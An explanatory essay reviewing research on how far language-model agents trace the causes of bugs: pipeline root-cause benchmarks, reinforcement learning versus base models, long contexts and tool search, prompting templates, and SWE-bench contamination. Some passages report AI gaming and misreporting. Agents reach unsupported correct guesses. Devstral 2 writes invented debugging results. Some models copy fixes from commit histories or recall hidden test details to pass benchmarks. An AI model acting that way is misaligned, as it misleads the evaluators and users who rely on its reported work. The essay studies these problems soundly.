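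Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measured the distance from symptom to cause in *DataTrace*, a conference paper. They worked with data pipelines, in which programs compute tables from other tables to produce a figure on a dashboard. A fault in an early table can make that figure wrong without any error message. They planted a fault in a working pipeline, so they knew its location, and gave an agent the symptom and tools for reading tables, code and logs. The agent had to name the faulty object and the kind of fault.

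In their main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should be $127 million. The links from the cause to the symptom are:

1. A table of exchange rates has its dates shifted by one, so it supplies the previous day's rates.
2. A table of payments uses these rates to convert foreign payments into dollars.
3. A revenue table adds up the converted payments.
4. The dashboard reads its figure from the revenue table.

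An agent that blames the dashboard or the revenue table has stopped too soon, since both correctly process the numbers they receive.

Two agents might both name the exchange rates. One of them inspected the rates and the payments and traced the tables back to their sources. The other read only the dashboard figure and a log, and then guessed. To tell them apart, Kwok and colleagues calculate

evidence recall = |V ∩ P| / |P|

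where V is the set of objects that the agent inspected and P is the set of objects on the path from the cause to the symptom. In the example, P consists of the three tables. The first agent scores 1. A correct answer counts as unsupported if its evidence recall is below 1/2, as the second agent's is.

Seven models available by July 2026 each made 128 attempts. They found the cause in 48% of attempts on average, from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol down to 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. About 18% of the correct answers were unsupported, but that share depends heavily on the threshold. In a larger collection of about 20,000 attempts, it rose from 31% at a threshold of 0.3 to 41% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.6.

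The lucky guess about exchange rates is unusual. All 75 unsupported correct answers involved faults that caused an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. When the only symptom was a wrong number, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. Error messages often reveal the cause. If somebody renames a column, for example, the message may contain its name, and the agent can repeat it without tracing anything. In an earlier pilot, GPT-5 found the cause every time a column had been renamed, but in 92% of its attempts it didn't have enough evidence for its correct answer.

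Inspecting evidence doesn't prove that an agent used it. Kwok and colleagues reran tasks with one model and hid each relevant object when the agent opened it. Of 17 answers that had been correct and supported, only 2 changed. The agents may have learned the same facts elsewhere or not needed them. In another test, based on real users' complaints about wrong reports, GPT-5 inspected everything on the path in all 20 attempts but still blamed the wrong object in 30% of them.

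### Accuracy by distance

The scores by distance (the number of links between the symptom and the cause) come from the pilot, which used older models.

| Model | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 38% | 6% | 6% |
| gpt-5-mini | 58% | 61% | 28% |
| gpt-5 | 88% | 89% | 67% |

In the practical sense, the two reasoning models, gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini, clearly traced causes further than gpt-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. gpt-4o-mini found the cause less than half the time even at one link. gpt-5-mini found it more than half the time at one and two links, and gpt-5 did so at all three distances. The percentages are consistent with 24 attempts per model at one link and 18 at each of the other distances. If so, gpt-5 found the cause 12 times at three links and gpt-4o-mini found it once, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

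Whether accuracy also fell more slowly depends on how one measures the fall. Between one link and three, gpt-4o-mini lost 32 points, gpt-5-mini 30 and gpt-5 21. Kwok and colleagues conclude that better models have higher accuracy at every distance but still lose much of it as the distance grows. Points may be the wrong unit, though, because gpt-4o-mini had only 38 to lose. If a model can go wrong at each link independently, its accuracy should follow

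A(d) = A(1) × q^(d−1)

where q is the probability of getting past one more link. The scores at one and three links imply a q of about 0.38 for gpt-4o-mini, 0.69 for gpt-5-mini and 0.87 for gpt-5. By this measure, the reasoning models did lose less at each link. The curve fits the middle column badly, however, and with 18 attempts per cell these values are rough.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the three models differ in size, age and training data. Error messages helped with some faults, so the agents did not always have to trace the whole distance to the cause. In a separate test, Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs from gpt-5-mini and described the symptom only in general terms. Its accuracy dropped from 35% to 10%, although it inspected more of the relevant objects than before.

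When gpt-4o-mini was wrong, it had usually traced the symptom toward its cause but stopped too early, naming something about one link short of the cause. gpt-5-mini gave no answer in 60% of its attempts, but when it did answer, it named the right object 88% of the time.

These results are weak evidence that gpt-5-mini is more cautious than gpt-4o-mini, because the numbers are tiny. The percentages are consistent with 20 attempts per model, so gpt-5-mini's 88% would be 7 correct answers out of 8. gpt-4o-mini, which always answered, would have been right 8 times out of 20, once more than gpt-5-mini. When gpt-5-mini failed to answer, it had probably run out of steps while it was still looking. Kwok and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that models rarely fail to answer when they have 35 steps, and that the many missing answers came from a tighter limit.

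For the seven newer models, accuracy approached zero at five links, though few tasks were that long. These models also had a limit of 1,024 tokens per turn. If that included their hidden thinking, it left very little room for a chain of thought, and the scores may underestimate what the models can do. Nobody has published the same test with thinking switched on and off, which would answer the question about o3 most directly.

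### New ability or better reliability

If reasoning models do trace causes further, their training may have taught them something new, or it may have made them do reliably what the base model did only occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

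Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 50% at least once, while the base model solves 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

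Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. Further training raised the score for a single attempt but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

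A base model could get the right number by luck, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. Luck is less of a concern in programming because a solution has to pass a set of tests. The researchers also found that the base model already gave the trained model's solutions a reasonable probability. Distillation, by contrast, let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

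There are good reasons not to apply this directly to o3. One of the programming comparisons started from a model already trained to follow instructions, and another from a distilled reasoning model, so they measured the effect of additional training on those models, not on a pure base model. One of the programming models learned from only 12,000 problems, which it had to solve in a single reply. OpenAI used far more computation for o3 and trained it to work with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger training runs, and practice over many turns with an environment, might produce new abilities.

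*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position. A curriculum gives the model problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could plausibly matter because when a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. Training first on easier problems of the same kind may raise the model's chance of solving the harder one from almost zero to a few percent, which is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to work.

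*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its training method steadily increased the depth of thinking in three of four additional models, all except Llama3-8B. The increase could reflect a new ability or more frequent use of an existing one. Sampling repeatedly from the models before this training would help show which.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used the networks' internal activity to sort the sentences in reasoning models' traces into 5 to 15 types. Such traces typically include checking a result, going back to an earlier step and setting a smaller goal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the model more likely to reason in that way.

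They then built a hybrid. The base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. When the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which type of step was due, and the researchers pushed the base model in that direction. They calculated how much of the gap this closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On three sets of maths problems, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained purely by reinforcement learning, although it steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For distilled models, it recovered about 11%. This agrees with the finding from repeated sampling that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use steps the base model could already carry out, while distillation taught them different steps.

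The hybrid still gets help from a model that can solve the problem. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the reasoning model might intervene a hundred times, each time choosing among several directions. These choices could carry information about the solution as well as about timing. Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few directions to pass on memorized answers. That seems right, but the choices could still give partial hints. It is also unclear whether the result holds for code.

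The training experiments in the data-pipeline study are closer to debugging. Kwok and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for finding the cause and inspecting the evidence. On the main tasks, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters found the cause in 5 of 128 attempts both before and after training, although more of its correct answers had enough support after training. On another set of about 500 tasks, where the model already succeeded fairly often, similar training raised its success rate from 29% to 37%.

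Qwen2.5-14B could identify a renamed column but almost never inspected the evidence first. Two rounds of training hardly changed this, because its attempts contained no examples of proper tracing to reward. The 30-billion-parameter model, which already inspected the evidence in about half of its correct answers, learned to do so more often. Training that model to copy ideal investigations instead lowered its accuracy from 29% to 17%. The distilled Qwen model's result on output prediction also suggests that new reasoning habits don't always help with code.

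Ability and reliability become harder to distinguish on long chains. Suppose that a base model gets each link right 80% of the time and training raises this to 95%. The chance of getting all the links right in a 20-link chain rises from about 1% to 36%. With 256 attempts, the base model would still succeed at least once about 95% of the time, so it already had the ability by the standard of repeated sampling. On a 60-link chain, its chance is about 1.5 in a million per attempt, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. The trained model would succeed about once in 22 attempts, so training has made the problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new kind of step.

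## Holding a codebase in context and searching it with tools

A language model can trace a cause only through code that is in its context window or that it memorized in training. The user can put all of the code into one prompt, or the model can work as an agent and choose which files to open. An agent's success therefore depends partly on how well it searches.

*JET* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes the loop they work in. At each step the model writes reasoning, a tool call, or both. The surrounding program runs any tool call, such as a search for a function's name, and adds the result to the context before the next step. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on steps.

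Many codebases are too large for any context window, so a model has to search them. *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) reports that Django, a framework for building websites, contains 6.2 million tokens, six times the largest context window on the market. But fixing a typical bug involves little of the code. In 752 bug fixes from Django and two other Python projects, the median fix edited two files. In Django, the edited files and all the files directly linked to them by imports typically came to about 115,000 tokens, which would have fitted into o3's window. Finding the relevant files is harder, because imports don't always connect them. Of the pairs of files that programmers changed in the same commit, 47% were not connected by a chain of imports or a matching test name.

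### Why a large window is not enough

A model can have code in its context window and still not use it well. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. They asked each model to recite the facts and the question, and separately to solve the problem. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model recited everything perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

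In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. Three lines later, it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't work out x3. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even when the researchers blocked the network from attending to the filler, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

These were weak models by today's standards, and the effect was uneven. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, while a Gemini model gained 6. Newer models are also much better at finding things in long texts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 96.3% on a test with eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for its predecessor. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with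 long contexts. That is probably right about finding things, but the small Llama model could also find its facts, and this test doesn't show whether Astra can connect two facts half a million tokens apart.

Real code is also more distracting than blank space. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a bug that made the mathematics library SymPy compare zero with the logical value "false" inconsistently. The model wrote a small, correct patch when given only the faulty file, but attempted a speculative redesign when given more code. In other cases the model needed the extra code to understand the bug, so leaving code out is risky too. Such distraction may be why o3 found Heelan's login bug less often when he gave it more of ksmbd's code.

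### Agents compared with long prompts

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, tested both methods on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5-nano, working as an agent with ordinary shell commands, fixed 31 of 100 bugs, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well. Their conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the successful ones tended to be shorter. The researchers then built prompts of 64,000 tokens that included every file the correct fix changes, and asked for a patch in a single reply. GPT-5-nano fixed none, and Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7%.

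Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by dividing the work into steps with short contexts, and that the models can't reason reliably over long ones. The claim about agents is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish the claim about long contexts. Only GPT-5-nano took both tests. Many of its patches failed because they gave wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. Wrong line numbers may prevent a patch from applying even if the idea behind it is correct, whereas an agent can edit the file directly, see that an edit has failed and try again. Raju and colleagues also report no run in which the model got the same files in a short prompt and had one chance to reply, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 31 to 0 came from the length of the prompt.

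Other results favour the long prompt. For *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) deleted the contents of the functions in 366 files, one file at a time, and had models rewrite each file from the rest of the code, which averaged 71,000 tokens. GPT-5 Mini passed all the tests for 33.4% of the files when it got all of that code in one prompt and 31.2% when it explored the code as an agent, a difference of about eight files. The agent reached 38.8% when it also had tools that did part of the tracing for it by listing which other files called the missing functions.

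Sehgal and colleagues tested Claude Haiku, a small model, on eight bugs in two projects small enough to fit into its context window. With the whole project in the prompt, the model named the faulty file in 14 of 16 attempts. When it had to find the file by keyword search, it succeeded in 6 of 24 and typically used up its 16 rounds of tool calls. Eight bugs are very few, but the gap is large. Searching with tools is unavoidable for a project as large as Django, but for smaller projects, whether it helps depends on how good the search is.

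### What agents read and what they keep

Most benchmarks record only whether the final patch passes the tests. *ContextBench* (2026) also examines what the agent read while working. For 1,136 bugs and feature requests in eight programming languages, experienced developers marked the code that a programmer needs to see. The marked code averages about 460 lines in four files per task, or around 9,000 tokens at 20 tokens a line.

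The benchmark logs every piece of code that an agent opens. Before submitting its patch, the agent also has to list the code it considers essential. Recall and precision compare this list with the code the developers marked. A third measure, the drop, is the share of the marked code that the agent opened but then left off its list. If G is the marked code, S the code the agent opened and A its list, then

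drop = 1 − |A ∩ G| / |S ∩ G|

Suppose a task requires 100 lines, and the agent opens 80 of them but lists only 60. Its recall is 60% and its drop is 25%. The table gives results for four models running as agents with plain shell commands, with recall and precision measured in lines.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
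| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

The two models with the highest recall solved the most tasks, although well over half of the lines they listed were unnecessary. Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 40% of the relevant code they had already found, which *ContextBench* gives as a likely reason for their lower success. This evidence is suggestive, but four models are too few to establish the explanation, and the lists include only what the agents reported as relevant. An agent could use a function and forget to list it. The evidence from Devstral 2 is especially doubtful because the model often wrote out a whole debugging session, including invented results, in one reply. *ContextBench* suggests that it had seen the benchmark's bugs in training.

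One of the failures shows more clearly how an agent can have the evidence and not use it. Django was ignoring a time-zone setting when a project used several databases. An agent called OpenHands searched for a function that exists only in the code for MySQL, one of the databases Django supports, and then concentrated on MySQL. It had listed the folders for two others, SQLite and Oracle, but never looked into them. Since it couldn't run MySQL, it reproduced the bug in SQLite, which proved that SQLite had the bug too. Then it fixed only the MySQL code. No search tool would have helped, because the agent's own test had already shown that the bug wasn't limited to MySQL.

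Information can also get lost between agents. In many coding tools, a main agent sends a second agent to search the repository and gets back a short report, which keeps irrelevant text out of the main agent's context. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, compared this design with a single agent that searches an index of the code by similarity of meaning. The single agent answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, and the two-agent design answered 46.2%. Of the two-agent design's failures, 41.8% occurred at the hand-off between agents, and these usually led to a confident wrong answer. The designs differ in search method as well as delegation, so the scores alone don't show which caused the gap, but the hand-off failures suggest that delegation caused much of it.

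### Making an agent check its assumptions

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, kept the tools the same and changed the instructions. They gave an agent two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would produce the same results on the project's tests. The agent could search and read the repository, and it could run small Python scripts of its own to check how the language behaves. It couldn't run the project's code or tests, so the task was a fairly pure test of tracing what the patched program does.

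Ugare and Chandra took the 170 pairs of patches from agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, choosing difficult ones. In some pairs both patches pass the tests, while in others the patches look alike but only one passes.

With the ordinary prompt, the agent explained its thinking freely and answered yes or no. The other prompt contained a template that Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal, because it has the structure of a proof but the agent fills it in with plain language. The agent had to:

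- state which files each patch changes, and how
- say for every relevant test whether it passes with each patch, and trace the code to explain why
- give a test on which the patches differ, or argue that no such test exists
- draw a conclusion from the definition of equivalence

Claude Opus 4.5 got 78.2% right with the ordinary prompt and 88.8% with the template. The template also increased its average number of steps from 10.1 to 28.2.

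Their main example is a bug in how Django prints years before 1000 with two digits. These are the two patches:

```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # first patch
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # second patch
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` function would pad the number to four digits, giving "0476". The last two characters are "76". The second patch divides 476 by 100, keeps the remainder and also prints "76". With the ordinary prompt, the agent reasoned this way and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

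But the file that the patches change defines its own function called `format`. Python looks up a name used inside a function first among that function's own variables, then in the rest of the file, and only then among the built-in functions. It therefore finds Django's `format`, which takes a date and a pattern in which "d" stands for the day of the month. With the first patch, the program stops with an error because the number 476 has no day of the month, while the second patch works.

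With the template, the agent had to trace the call. It searched the file for a definition of `format`, found one on line 340 and worked out the rest. The causal chain is short and mostly within one file. With the ordinary prompt, the agent failed because it never checked whether `format` had its usual meaning, and a larger context window wouldn't have changed that.

The Django example is a little misleading about where the improvement came from. The published percentages are consistent with 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. If those were the counts, the template raised correct answers from 78 to 93 on the equivalent pairs and from 55 to 58 on the others. It mostly stopped the agent from seeing differences that didn't matter, and helped it catch only three more real ones like the one in Django.

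Ugare and Chandra also tried the template on three other tasks. In one, the agent compared another agent's patch with the correct fix. In another, it had five guesses to find all the faulty places in a Java program, given a failing test but no error message. In the third, it answered 15 questions about code, and other models graded the answers.

| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
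| Similar patches (170 pairs) | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Patch against correct fix (200 patches) | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Finding faults (90 bugs) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Questions about code (15) | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The evidence that the template helps is good for comparing patches but weak for other tasks. On the 90 bugs, Opus found four more with the template, and Sonnet found one fewer. It is also unclear whether the template helped because of its structure or because it made the agent work longer. An agent given the ordinary prompt and told to keep checking for 28 steps might also have improved.

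One of the Java bugs comes closest to what programmers claimed about o3. Mockito, a testing library, crashed because a function kept calling itself endlessly. With the ordinary prompt, Opus identified that function as the cause, but the fault was in another function that had run earlier. Mockito keeps a table of what each type in a program stands for, and the earlier function had replaced a harmless entry with one that defined T as T. The crashing function then kept looking up T and getting T back. With the template, Opus followed the table back to the function that wrote the bad entry and ranked it first.

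### The errors that remained

Even with the template, Opus misjudged 19 of the 170 pairs. In about half of these, it missed a real difference, usually because it hadn't followed every relevant path through the code or had overlooked something that a test checks. When it compared patches with the correct fix, it still sometimes assumed what a function does without tracing it. When it didn't have the source code of an outside library, it guessed what the library's functions do from their names. Sometimes it noticed a difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

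When searching for faults, Opus often missed bugs in classes that the test never calls directly. One test calls the part of a library that reads a table from a text file, but the bug is in a separate class that holds the settings for reading it, and Opus consistently overlooked that class. Indirect causes like this make large codebases difficult, and a template that tells the agent to trace the test's calls may steer it away from such classes.

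More thorough tracing can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When asked whether a check was necessary, Opus traced five functions, found a case that seemed to require it, and confidently answered yes, but code further along already handled that case.

### Whether the depth belongs to the model

If a model traces further because someone makes it look things up, the improvement may come from the model or from the procedure. Experiments that keep the model fixed show that the procedure matters a great deal. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 name the files that a fix would have to change. Its F1 score was 0.199 when it couldn't open the repository and had to guess file names, and 0.677 when it could explore the repository over many turns. Most of that difference reflects missing information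 rather than poor reasoning. Adding a team of specialist agents didn't help, and a larger model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 0.751.

In Ugare and Chandra's tests, access to tools did not improve Opus's results until the instructions required the model to use them thoroughly. When it compared patches with the correct fix, Opus scored 87.5% in a single reply with the changed files in the prompt, 87.0% as an agent that could explore the whole repository, and 93.0% as an agent with the template.

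There is a good case for counting tool use as part of reasoning. A programmer who looks up a definition in Django and takes notes on it is still reasoning, and isn't expected to memorize the whole codebase. Codex now lets GPT-6 Astra do something similar by keeping notes when its context window fills up and searching its earlier work. On the account of reasoning as adaptive search, each step must depend on what the last one found, whether the new information came from a file or from the model's own trace. The template also contained no facts about Django. Opus itself chose to look for a local `format`, applied Python's rules for looking up names, and drew the conclusion.

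The opposing argument is that tools and templates can hide weak tracing. The template works because its designers knew that models guess from names, so they made it require the steps a careful programmer would take unprompted. The same model still guesses when someone asks it an ordinary question. Notes can hide even more. When Sehgal and colleagues gave Haiku a stronger model's notes on the same eight bugs, it named the faulty file in 21 of 24 attempts, compared with 6 of 24 without them. The notes recorded the root cause, so Haiku mostly had to find the stronger model's diagnosis and accept it.

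Distinguishing tools by what they return resolves much of this disagreement. A text search returns matching code, and the model still has to work out what follows from it. A test run or a debugger shows what the code does, and a dynamic slice shows the causal chain behind a result, so each of these replaces some of the tracing. The agents that judged patches could search the project's code but not run it. Their better scores are therefore evidence that Opus could trace further than it did with the ordinary prompt, and that its shortfall was partly a matter of habit. But the missed settings class suggests a limit that the template didn't remove.

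The division is different again for o3, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it when to use tools. If a model has learned to check a definition before relying on it, that habit is in its weights and is as much a part of the model as its knowledge of Python. A fair comparison of o3 with an older model would give both the same text search, template and limit on steps, and then lengthen the chain. A second run with all the relevant code in a short prompt and no tools would show how much of o3's lead came from searching.

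## Recall or reasoning when the problem is changed

A model can correctly identify a bug without tracing the code if its training data contained the bug report and the fix. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers appear in the training data. To estimate its effect, they change a problem so that its logic stays the same but a remembered answer no longer helps, then measure how much accuracy falls.

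The faulty shop program from earlier prints 60 for its four items. A model that has seen the example can give that number without reading the code. For three items at 70, 30 and 5 euros, the same program prints 75, which the model has to work out. Renaming the functions, as in Højer's stability condition, is a milder change. The answer for the original four items is still 60, but the model may fail to recall it if its memory depends on names such as `discount_for`.

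A drop in accuracy has at least two possible causes. Suppose that a model solves a share m of the original tasks only because it remembers the answers, and that the altered versions are harder, so that it loses a further share h. Then

drop = m + h

and the scores alone can't separate the two. If new numbers merely make the arithmetic messier, accuracy falls even though the model remembered nothing. The drop can also understate the role of memory, since a model that knows a published fix by heart may still produce it after somebody renames the variables. Nor does the accuracy that survives have to come from reasoning in a strict sense. It may be what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension, where the model only recognizes a familiar type of problem.

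### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the text of a bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file contained the bug. A model can't trace a bug through code it hasn't seen, so a correct answer has to come from clues in the report or from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 did best, naming the correct file 76% of the time.

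To judge that figure, Liang and colleagues needed similar bugs that the models were less likely to have memorized. They took other reports from the original SWE-bench, mostly newer reports from the same projects, and reports from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of reports for which each named a correct file.

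| Bug reports | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 73 | 62 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69 | 71 | 59 |
| Newer reports, same projects | 59 | 56 | 48 |
| Seven other projects | 55 | 56 | 47 |

(The abstract puts the best score on the other projects at 53%, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

The fall from 76% to 59% within the same projects is the best evidence that o3 remembered particular bugs. It isn't conclusive, because the newer bugs may be harder to locate and the projects may have moved files since o3's training. Clues in the reports don't explain the pattern. About a quarter of the reports mention the path of the faulty file, but on reports that contain no paths or import lines, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects.

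But a model can name the correct file without remembering the fix. One bug report says that `RidgeClassifierCV`, a class in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, rejects a certain setting. A programmer who knows the library would look in the file for ridge regression, and a model trained on the library's code can do the same. The 55% on other projects suggests how often this sort of knowledge is enough. That leaves about 20 of o3's 76 percentage points as a rough estimate of what came from knowing the benchmark's own bugs or projects.

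o3 was 14 points ahead of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 8 points ahead on the other projects. Some of its lead on the benchmark may therefore come from memory, but not all of it. Even the 8 points have nothing to do with following code, since neither model saw any.

Liang and colleagues also looked for word-for-word copying. They gave the models the lines just before a passage that the official fix had changed and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, GPT-4o in about 18%, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be chance, since a fix can be one obvious line. In a harder test, they removed whole functions from a file for the models to fill in. Of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote for SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% matched the official code, compared with 13.9% for the other projects. For o3-mini, the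 figures were 3.6% and 2.5%. They did not run either test on o3 itself.

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They used a stricter measure, counting an answer only if it included every file that the fix changed. Given only the report, Claude 3.5 identified all of these files for 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 12% of those in BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects.

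That gap exaggerates the effect of memory, because it also depends on how many files a typical fix involves. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 73% of the reports and every correct file for 65%, so most fixes probably involve a single file. On BeetleBox the figures were 43% and 12%, which suggests that fixes there involve more files. Claude 3.5's score on SWE-bench Verified is more than five times its BeetleBox score when an answer must name every correct file, but about 1.7 times when one correct file is enough.

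SWE-bench Verified is contaminated, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Prathifkumar and colleagues write that models always do significantly better on SWE-bench Verified, but when Claude 3.5 also had a list of the project's files, it named at least one correct file for 84% of the problems there and 87% of a set of bugs from January 2025.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026

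OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the bug report for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames, Gemini produced the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't measure how much of a model's score depends on having seen them.

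Failing a task is not evidence that o3 reasoned badly if the task's description, or the tests that check the fix, have serious flaws. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found such flaws in 59.4% of them. For one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

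Passing a task may even be evidence of memory. To pass another task, a model must add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a guess that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and a statement that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card, scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Some of those passes may come from skilled guessing, since a programmer who studies a project's conventions can often predict the names its developers would choose. But they are weak evidence of whether the model could find the cause of a problem.

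Anthropic did look for memorization in the same system card, and found signs of it in all three versions of SWE-bench it checked. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then wrote helper functions identical to those in the official one. Anthropic had another instance of Claude compare every patch with the official fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorized the fix. Removing the suspicious tasks, 8% to 15% of each benchmark, narrowed the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Before the removal, the lead was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

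This is fairly good evidence that memory doesn't explain the improvement from one model to the next. The main weakness is that the method looks for copied code and comments, so it would probably miss a case where a model remembered only which function was at fault and wrote its own repair.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the company's February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

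According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. These models looked up the fix in the repository instead of remembering it or working it out, and filtering the training data would not prevent that.

### The same bugs under other names

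The most direct test of memory on SWE-bench Verified leaves the bugs in place and disguises the repositories. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` wherever it occurs. A program translated between the disguised version the agent saw and the real one, so the original tests could still grade the result.

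| Model | Solved, original (%) | Solved, disguised (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 81 |

Gemini's result is for the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its larger drop is not surprising. For the other models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the report lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 2 points and did not lower the scores of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini.

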